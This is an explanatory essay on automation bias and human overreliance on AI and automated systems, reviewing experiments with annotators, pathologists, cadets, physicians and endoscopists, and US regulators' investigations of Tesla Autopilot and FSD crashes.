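Companies now employ many people to check and correct data produced by AI systems. The largest single experiment here, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), reproduced this work. The researchers recruited 2,784 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and paid them £1.95 each. Every participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact supplied these figures themselves, modelling the errors on mistakes that language models had made in the same task.

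In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for the others. The remaining seven were the same for everyone, and four of them were wrong. Only these seven counted towards the results. The researchers regret that they had no group working without suggestions. They can therefore compare versions of the task, but cannot tell how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

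Participants judged about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly. Accepting all seven would have given 43% accuracy, so they improved on the supposed AI. Their success depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

The same lack of knowledge also made people reject good output. One AI suggestion, for the company BlackBerry, was correct, but seeing this required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly, and the rest rejected it.

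Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to object. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others then had to find and enter the correct one. The second group marked fewer figures as wrong and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI when doing so takes more effort. But this group also rejected fewer correct figures, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less likely to object in general, without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. Some may have noticed an error and approved it anyway to avoid entering a correction.

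That fits the view that people weigh the effort of a check against its benefit. The effect of payment fits it less well. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and this made no meaningful difference. However, the bonus was small and unlikely, and no bonus could have taught participants the reporting rules during the task. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people may already have been doing their best.

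The participants' attitudes made more difference than the bonus or the early suggestions. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey on their views of AI and automation. Those with more negative views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else that sceptical people share may explain their results.

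### Thirty-five recent studies

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. They attribute automation bias to a combination of factors, including the user's expertise, knowledge of AI and cognitive style, and how demanding an output is to verify.

The last of these qualifies the previous section's explanation based on competing tasks. In the experiments of Parasuraman and colleagues, people detected failures very well when monitoring was their only job. But an earlier review of medical and other studies by Lyell and Coiera (2017), cited by Romeo and Conti, found automation bias in people with a single task too, and linked it to how hard the output was to verify. Both findings can be right. A gauge in the wrong position is easy to recognise once somebody looks at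 it, so the main danger is that nobody looks. Beck's participants had nothing else to do and were looking straight at the table, but most of them still missed an error they lacked the knowledge to recognise.

Romeo and Conti's review cannot show how common overreliance is. They searched for papers that used terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance", and left out studies of trust that did not address overreliance. Their search was less likely to find studies that used another name for it, or that examined how AI helps people without considering it. They also excluded preprints and conference papers, and so much of the work in computer science. They added further studies from reference lists and their own files, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set.

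### People who reject good advice

A separate line of research has found that people can trust algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. According to Beck and colleagues' summary, people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans overall. Logg, Minson and Moore described the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", in 2019. Participants in their experiments moved about 45% of the way from their own estimate to an algorithm's, a "weight of advice" of 0.45. Rosbach and colleagues compare this with a typical weight of about 0.30 in research on advice in general. They also cite a study in which general practitioners gave an AI's estimates of cancer risk a weight of 0.54.

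Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion are compatible because they involve different standards. People show appreciation when they give an algorithm more weight than they would give a person, and aversion when they give it less weight than its record deserves. Someone can show both by preferring the algorithm to a colleague while still using it too little.

To decide whether a weight of 0.45 is too high or too low, one needs to know how good the advice is. Suppose that a person's errors and the algorithm's errors are independent and that neither tends to be too high or too low. The weight that makes the combined estimate most accurate is then

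best weight = (person's typical error)² ÷ [(person's typical error)² + (algorithm's typical error)²]

The table is for a hypothetical pathologist whose estimates are typically wrong by 15 percentage points when she works alone. It compares her best possible results with her results if she always gives the advice a weight of 0.45.

| Typical error of the advice | Best weight | Her error at the best weight | Her error at 0.45 |
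|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.69 | 8.3 points | 9.4 points |
| 15 points | 0.50 | 10.6 points | 10.7 points |
| 30 points | 0.20 | 13.4 points | 15.8 points |

A user who gives advice the same weight whatever its quality relies too little on a good algorithm and loses some of its benefit. She relies too much on a poor one and does slightly worse than she would have alone. The same habit therefore counts as algorithm aversion in one experiment and automation bias in another, depending on the algorithm the researchers chose.

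People adjust to the quality of the advice to some extent. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's predictions a weight of about 0.44 on average, and less when the predictions were poor. But they still moved towards predictions that were further from the truth than their own first estimates. They crossed the 25% line to join the AI in only 67 of 560 judgments. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that automation bias was not the main bias in their study, since the experts seemed reluctant to accept contrary suggestions, whether right or wrong.

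Participants in the annotation experiment whose first three suggestions were all wrong rejected slightly more correct figures afterwards, but the difference was small enough to be chance. If seeing an algorithm err puts people off, the effect should have been clearer. Some participants may have missed the early errors, since Beck and colleagues describe no feedback during the task. Participants also had the table in front of them each time, so they could judge every figure on its merits. Aversion after an error may be stronger where people learn the result but cannot check the next output, as with a forecast. Beck and colleagues cite other research that did find an effect of order, in which people relied more on a system and made more errors when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

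### From the laboratory to work

Three of these experiments report enough detail to compare their conditions with those of a real job.

| Experiment | Cases in which the system failed | What participants received | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, first study | 12 of 100 events | Course credit | Scripted aid in a flight simulation |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of the images | Nothing reported; the experts volunteered | Image-recognition model |
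| Beck and colleagues | 4 of the 7 suggestions that counted | £1.95, and for half of them a chance of £0.75 more | Suggestions written by the researchers |

Few organisations would keep a system that was wrong in more than half of cases. Researchers use high error rates because they would otherwise need thousands of cases to observe a few mistakes, but these rates exaggerate the total harm. If the aid in Skitka's experiment had failed on one event in 100 and the students using it had otherwise behaved the same, they would have got about 12 more events right than the unaided students, instead of five more. But they might also have missed a larger share of such rare failures.

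High error rates also favour sceptical reviewers. Suppose a sceptical reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct outputs, while an enthusiastic reviewer catches 60% and rejects 10%. If four outputs in seven are wrong, as in the annotation experiment, the sceptic is right 80% of the time and the enthusiast 73%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic's accuracy stays at 80% but the enthusiast's rises to 88.5%. An employer who hired only sceptics because of Beck and colleagues' results might therefore make a team that uses a good system less accurate. Hiring only sceptics could still be right if missed errors were much more harmful than false alarms.

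The low stakes are harder to correct for. Mistakes in the experiments could not hurt anyone, so participants had less reason to be careful than they would have at work. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their experts, who had no background information on the patients, may have been less diligent than usual. But neither accountability nor a bonus changed behaviour significantly in the experiments that tried them, and professional pilots shut down an engine against their own stated judgment. Both incentives were mild, and real responsibility may do more. Real jobs also bring backlogs and interruptions, however, which leave less time for checking, and a countdown beside each image reproduces these poorly.

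Most of the experiments were also short. Skitka's students worked for a little over an hour, and Beck's participants looked at ten tables. If trust grows over months because people stop finding errors, as the previous section described, experiments this short will miss that growth and may understate overreliance among long-term users.

The age of the systems matters most when interpreting the overreliance rates. Skitka's aid gave brief commands that students could check against a gauge on the same screen, whereas a chatbot can produce a page of fluent argument whose sources the user would have to look up. The pathology model gave a percentage and marked the cells it had detected on the image, and the suggestions in the annotation experiment did not come from a language model. The rates from these three studies therefore cannot be applied to today's chatbots or to AI agents that carry out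 long tasks on their own.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Pilots and students followed wrong directives that contradicted reliable instruments, and pathology experts shifted their judgements towards predictions worse than their own. The randomised comparison in Skitka's first study shows that the aid itself caused people to miss events they would otherwise have noticed. However, the error rates vary too much to generalise from one job to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) likewise notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

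All these figures also assume that the researchers knew the right answers. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) examines what happens when they do not. In its experiment, the same participants labelled medical images with and without AI assistance, and their answers were scored against both the dataset's original labels and the consensus of expert radiologists. The original labels may miss the same abnormalities as the AI, in which case scoring against them penalises participants who correctly disagree with the AI and rewards those who accept its mistakes.

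Suppose that an AI misses ten abnormalities in 100 images and is otherwise correct, and that the official labels miss six of the same ten. A reviewer who accepts every AI result is right on 90 images but scores 96 when graded against the labels. A reviewer who finds all ten abnormalities is right on all 100 but scores 94. The careless reviewer gets the better score, and the AI seems more helpful than it is. An employer can make the same mistake by grading staff against records that the system helped to create.

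## Whether experience and training reduce overreliance

Qualification standards are based on the assumption that people who understand a system will rely on it more appropriately. Kahn and colleagues recommend such standards because they think users' misunderstanding of what a system can do contributes significantly to incidents of harm. But they write that even the most experienced and knowledgeable users can overrely on a badly designed system. For example, the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning knew that the warning alone was not enough to justify doing so.

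"Understanding" can mean at least four things, each of which affects the decision to check an output differently. The table uses the example of the radiologist with the fracture software and the terms of the earlier model. In that model, p is the chance that an output is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds the error, and c is the burden of checking.

| Kind of understanding | Example | Effect on checking |
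|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI in general | She knows that image-recognition software learns from examples and can fail on unusual images | Tells her that p is above zero, but not how high it is |
| Knowledge of this system's failures | She knows that the software is less accurate on spines than on wrists | Gives her a better estimate of p for each image |
| Skill in the task | She can find a fracture without help | Raises d, and lowers c because she checks faster |
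| Practice in catching errors | She has worked through cases that the software got wrong, and learned which errors she missed | Gives her a habit of looking and a realistic idea of d |

People can understand AI without being skilled at the task it assists with, and the reverse. For example, a software engineer who knows a great deal about AI may be unable to read an X-ray, and a senior radiologist who reads X-rays very well may know nothing about the software.

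### Knowledge of AI in general

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

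Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants' background in AI, based on two quiz questions, how much they had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications. In their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. The researchers had predicted this pattern from the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They expected beginners to distrust AI, people with slight knowledge to trust it without seeing its limits, and people with a strong background to know when to question it.

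The falling part of the curve is less certain than the rising part. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on the background scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The model contains the terms

1.289 × B − 1.547 × B²

where B is the background score, and a higher total means more switching. The total peaks at B = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or 0.42, so over the range where most participants fell, the model links more background to more switching. It gives 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest actual score, 0.86, it gives roughly 19%, about the same as for people with no background at all. The unadjusted averages do peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.22, and then fall, so the curve is not simply a product of the formula.

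Changing an answer is also not necessarily overreliance, since a person who abandons a wrong answer on good advice has relied on it appropriately. A more useful measure is the share of changes that led to the right answer. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, among participants who did badly in the practice rounds, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This supports the idea that knowledgeable people rely on AI better, although this measure leaves out the good advice that people ignored.

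Most participants lacked the skill to judge the advice, and knowing how AI works does not help much if one cannot tell whether the aircraft pictured is friendly. With no time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, when guessing would have given 2.5. Those who got all five right later changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

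The survey compared different people at one time and involved no teaching about AI, so it does not show that people move along this curve as they learn. If they do, a short introductory course could increase overreliance by making wary beginners overconfident.

### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilian participants from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the right answer, civilians switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of rounds and cadets in 3.9%. These percentages are shares of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 18% and 8%, according to the researchers'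 model.

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and their average background score was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the civilians. Yet this score did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice in a model that also included whether a person was a cadet. Practice scores did not predict it either, although the cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft and the civilians 52%. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the cadets' advantage probably comes from military training in making decisions, but they do not claim to prove it. The advantage may also reflect other differences between the groups, since the civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025.

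The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to what they were told about an adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing testing. The civilians' rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, but the participants could not have known this, and outside an experiment it would be sensible to give a tested system more weight.

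Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that civilians and cadets rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 45.1% and 44.4% of rounds. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from overreliance did not make them more willing to accept good advice. This comparison seems flawed. The 702 civilians completed 3,510 easier rounds and had AI advice in about 45% of them, or some 1,580. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. People who were right from the start and had no reason to change would then count as having rejected good advice. The cadets were more skilled and so probably right at the start more often, which means that equal rates could hide a real difference in underreliance.

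### Doctors who had taken an AI course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a course on AI. According to DecenTrialz's registry entry for the trial, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, participants needed at least ten hours of instruction in ChatGPT or a similar model, including hands-on practice in evaluating its output. The required training therefore covered general knowledge and some practice in catching errors.

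NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 doctors took part and that their course lasted 20 hours. Each doctor received six descriptions of fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed suggestions did significantly worse. GPT-4o is now an old model, but this matters little to the result because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

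Wrong advice still affected doctors in the trial after 20 hours of instruction. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because both groups had taken it. For example, if flawed suggestions lowered scores by 10 points among trained doctors and 25 among untrained doctors, the course would have prevented more than half of the harm. If scores fell by 10 points with or without training, it would have prevented none. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, and then give some doctors in each group flawed suggestions.

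The gap between the groups also combines two effects, since correct suggestions may have raised one group's scores while flawed ones lowered the other's. If, for example, doctors scored 70 alone, 85 with correct suggestions and 68 with flawed ones, the groups would differ by 17 points even though the flawed suggestions lowered scores by only two.

A training course can reduce overreliance and still make decisions worse. For example, if a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a reviewer catches 4 of the 10 errors but wrongly rejects 5 correct answers, the final accuracy is 89%. The table shows how two different lessons might change this result.

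| Lesson | Errors caught (of 10) | Correct answers rejected (of 90) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 89% |
| AI makes mistakes, so be careful | 6 | 14 | 82% |
| This system makes mistakes in these cases | 8 | 5 | 93% |

The general warning makes the reviewer more suspicious of everything, which reduces overreliance from 60% to 40% but nearly triples underreliance. Both lessons would appear successful on a test containing only wrong answers.

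### Practice with a system's failures

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Manzey had already helped run experiments on training that exposed people to a system's failures before they used it for real. This training reduced some errors but did not prevent them all.

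In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students learned to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its output by clicking on gauges and graphs, which stayed visible for only ten seconds at a time. They also had two other tasks.

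The researchers warned every student that the aid could fail. About half of the students received only this warning, and the aid worked perfectly throughout their training. For the rest, the aid failed to report two of the ten training faults, and feedback ensured that they learned about both. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

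| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned and shown missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Experience of missed alarms reduced omission errors but not commission errors. Students who had seen the aid miss faults checked the system more while the aid was silent, at 19 clicks a minute compared with 14 for other students. But when the aid made a diagnosis, they verified it no more thoroughly than the others, looking at about 60% of the relevant readings.

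In an earlier experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper exposed students to wrong diagnoses during training. According to Bahner and colleagues' summary, the students then checked diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. People who learn that one function is unreliable do not automatically distrust the other. This is sensible, since a system with a poor alarm can still have a good diagnostic program. But training on one type of failure may leave users unprepared for another, so a person who has passed a test on false alarms or wrong answers may still miss problems the system fails to report.

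Direct experience worked quickly. At the second missed alarm, after a single real failure, students who had received only the warning did almost as well as the others. Learning from a real failure is acceptable in a simulator but may not be in a hospital or a cockpit. The analysis included 23 students and the test immediately followed the training, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit would last for months.

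Of the students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 80% had skipped at least some of the readings they needed. The other 20% had looked at every reading that could have proved the aid wrong and followed it anyway. More practice in checking would help the first group, but the second group needed to interpret the readings correctly or give them more weight than the aid's advice, which takes skill in the task as well as a habit of checking.

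### Years on the job

Users who stop checking an automated system get no practice in catching its errors, however long they use it. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more susceptible than inexperienced ones to omission errors, which are failures to notice problems the system has not reported. In a 2023 study of radiologists reading mammograms, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong AI recommendations significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience, although less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow them. The two results are compatible if skill at the task helps people recognise wrong advice, while familiarity with a reliable system leads them to look less often for problems it has not reported.

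Experience can also change how people supervise a system, which makes their reliance harder to measure. A programmer new to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on its own, may approve every step before the agent takes it. Some months later, she may let it work without asking and interrupt when something looks wrong. She may have become careless, or she may have learned which steps are safe and now spend her time on the results.

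We can't tell from the approval rate which explanation is right, but other records might help. If she interrupts the agent more often than before, mostly when it is going wrong, and few errors remain in the finished code, she has probably found a better way to supervise it. If she rarely interrupts and more errors get through, she has probably stopped supervising it. Her new method of watching the results also depends on being able to undo the agent's actions. It is a reasonable way to catch a badly written function, but not the deletion of a customer database.

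### Losing the skill to check

Even a well-trained user may become worse at checking a system's output if the system does the work that maintained her skills. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, only one study has provided direct evidence of this in doctors. Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without polyp-detection software at four Polish centres, in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

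The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided procedures (226 of 795) before the software arrived and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later procedures. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

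Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, and they had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used it. According to the review, the detection rate could have fallen because of a general trend, the season or a change in the type of patient. A change in patients is a particular concern because the study left out procedures done with AI. If staff tended to use the software for patients more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. A stronger study would follow doctors with and without access to the software over the same months and compare their unaided performance.

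Even if the software caused the fall, it may have changed the doctors' habits rather than reduced their skill. They may have become used to waiting for a marker on the screen and searched less carefully when there was none. A reminder or a few supervised procedures might reverse that habit, while lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma, so habit is at least as plausible, but the detection rate cannot distinguish the two.

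Training with AI may improve beginners' skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with detection software and doctors who had learned without it. Those who had trained with the software scored better on quality measures when they later worked independently. The software may have taught them what to look for, which experienced doctors already know. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual differences in ability could easily explain the result.

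### Why a qualification would need renewing

If using a system can weaken the skills needed to check it, a user's certificate becomes less informative as they do the work it permits. Ordinary results may not reveal this decline. Suppose that detection software finds 90% of adenomas and a doctor finds 60% of those it misses, so that together they find 96%. If she later finds only 30% of those the software misses, the combined rate falls by just three percentage points, to 93%, even though her contribution has halved. The loss becomes obvious when the software breaks down or when she sees a group of patients for whom it works badly.

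A doctor's unaided work may not reveal a fall in detection rate either, because one person performs too few procedures. The 19 doctors in the Polish study averaged about 42 unaided colonoscopies each before the software arrived and 34 afterwards. An employer would need about 820 procedures from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor's rate, at the usual 5% significance level. A prepared test needs far fewer cases, since every case can contain an adenoma. If a doctor's detection rate in such a test fell by the same proportion, from 80% to 63%, about 110 cases each time would be enough.

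The repeated tests without AI that Di Santi and Florida propose give a simple measure of change:

drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) ÷ time between the tests

A negative figure means that unaided ability is declining. In the Polish study, the midpoints of the two periods were three months apart, so the drift was −6.0 ÷ 3, or −2 percentage points a month. This rate cannot be used as a forecast, because two measurements do not show whether a decline continues, slows or reverses.

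An unaided test measures only skill in the task. Someone who finds every adenoma alone might still assume there are none when the software flags nothing, so practice in catching errors has to be tested separately, with a system that is sometimes wrong. The four kinds of understanding go out of date for different reasons. Task skill fades when people do not use it, but knowledge of a system's failures can become wrong as soon as the supplier releases an update that fixes old errors and introduces new ones. A yearly test would be too infrequent for a system that changes every month. No study described here shows how soon a person needs retesting, so an organisation would have to begin with short intervals and lengthen them if scores did not fall.

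## Partly automated cars and drivers who need no extra qualification

In the United States, an ordinary driving licence is enough to use a car that steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, although supervising such a car takes different skills from driving one by hand. Software updates also change these cars, but nobody retests the driver.

### What the driver must do at Level 2

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. Level 1 systems help with either steering or speed, and Level 2 systems control both at once. At Level 3 the car does the driving and prompts the person to take over when necessary, while at Levels 4 and 5 no person ever has to step in. A Level 2 driver must step in when necessary without being prompted. Kahn and colleagues note that the person is still driving at this level, even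 with both feet off the pedals.

Tesla's Autopilot and its more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD) are Level 2 systems. So are Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), states in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) that the driver of any Level 2 system "remains fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic laws.

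### How drivers learn what a car can do

Many drivers get their first idea of a system from its name. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) criticises the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control and may lead drivers to trust the system too much. Other manufacturers generally use words such as "assist" or "team", which imply that the driver and the car work together.

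After that, drivers learn by using the system. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which untrained people began misusing or misunderstanding driver-assistance systems after only a few encounters. People who had first used a more capable system also carried their trust over to other, possibly less capable ones. A long run of uneventful trips then strengthens that trust through the feedback process described earlier. Even Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote after testing Autopilot in 2016 that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, while acknowledging that this was "not a recommended use".

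Finally, a wireless software update may change overnight how the car behaves. The update comes with written notes, which the driver can ignore. A driver who learned the car's behavior from experience with the old version may not know that it has changed.

In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. It found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. The survey measured attitudes rather than driving, and people who buy different cars may differ in other ways. But the systems' names alone probably don't explain the results, since Super Cruise users were the most comfortable even though "Autopilot" implies more automation. Hours of hands-free driving may influence users' attitudes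 more than the system's name does.

### What investigators found about Autopilot

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to Kahn and colleagues, Autopilot had failed to distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. NHTSA closed its investigation without identifying a pattern of safety defects, but said this did not rule out a defect.

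A much larger investigation ended in April 2024. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups.

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
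|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off the automatic steering without meaning to, and the car left the road | 111 | 0 |

In the last group, the driver had usually turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automated steering but not the cruise control, so the car held its speed but no longer steered itself to stay in its lane. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the automated steering switched off.

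For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible before the impact. In 59 it was at least five seconds, and in 19 of those at least ten. A simple calculation shows what five seconds allows. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is

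1.5 × 31.3 + 31.3² ÷ (2 × 7) = 117 metres

The car covers that distance in 3.7 seconds at full speed, so on a dry road the driver could have stopped with more than a second to spare. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with usable records of the driver's response, the driver did not brake at all or braked less than a second before impact.

These drivers had passed Tesla's own checks for engagement. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use very freely. The other systems tested let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed, but Autopilot resisted them and switched its steering off if they persisted, which may have discouraged people from taking part in the driving.

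The regulator identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" appeared to play a role. Being foreseeable makes the misuse partly a design fault, because a manufacturer that can predict how drivers will misuse a system can be expected to guard against it.

Like the AI Incident Database, these crash records cannot be used to calculate a rate of overreliance, because they omit the failures that attentive drivers caught. Investigators also could not establish how often cars on Autopilot crash, because Tesla largely receives data only from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. The figures are good evidence that inattentive drivers failed to prevent avoidable crashes, but they do not show whether Autopilot made driving more or less dangerous overall.

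### The recall and its uncertain effect

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars by sending them new software. The company accepted that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to Kahn and colleagues, the update made visual alerts more prominent, simplified how drivers switch the automatic steering on and off, and added checks when they switch it on. It could also suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, but Tesla did not add any training.

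Four months later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars and notes that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and was easy to reverse. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that in the agency's tests with the cabin camera covered, warnings began the same way before and after the update.

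Twenty crashes do not prove that the update failed. In the year to August 2023, the regulator counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 18 a month, whereas twenty in roughly four and a half months is fewer than five a month. But cars received the update gradually, crash reports arrive late, and nobody has published the distance that updated cars drove on Autopilot, so this apparent fall is only weak evidence that the update worked. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99%, had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but this figure does not show whether drivers changed their behaviour. The regulator does not appear to have published a conclusion.

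### Newer crashes and a contested verdict

NHTSA turned to FSD in October 2025, when it began examining 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, in which cars using the system reportedly broke traffic laws, mostly by running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. Ott (2026) reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the number of complaints had reached 62 by December. The agency is asking whether drivers had enough warning or time to intervene. If a car turns into oncoming traffic and gives its driver half a second to respond, the crash is not caused by overreliance, and training would not prevent it.

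A separate investigation concerns fog, glare and other conditions that impair FSD's cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes reviewed, the system either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or warned the driver only just before impact. Drivers who took the absence of a warning as a sign that the cameras had a clear view made an omission error. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

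The main crash Condon discusses shows why the automation should not be blamed too quickly. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that FSD was on, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) reported further deaths, based on partly redacted federal records. A record that a system was engaged does not establish what the driver was doing or whether the system was at fault.

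In one such case, in April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages.

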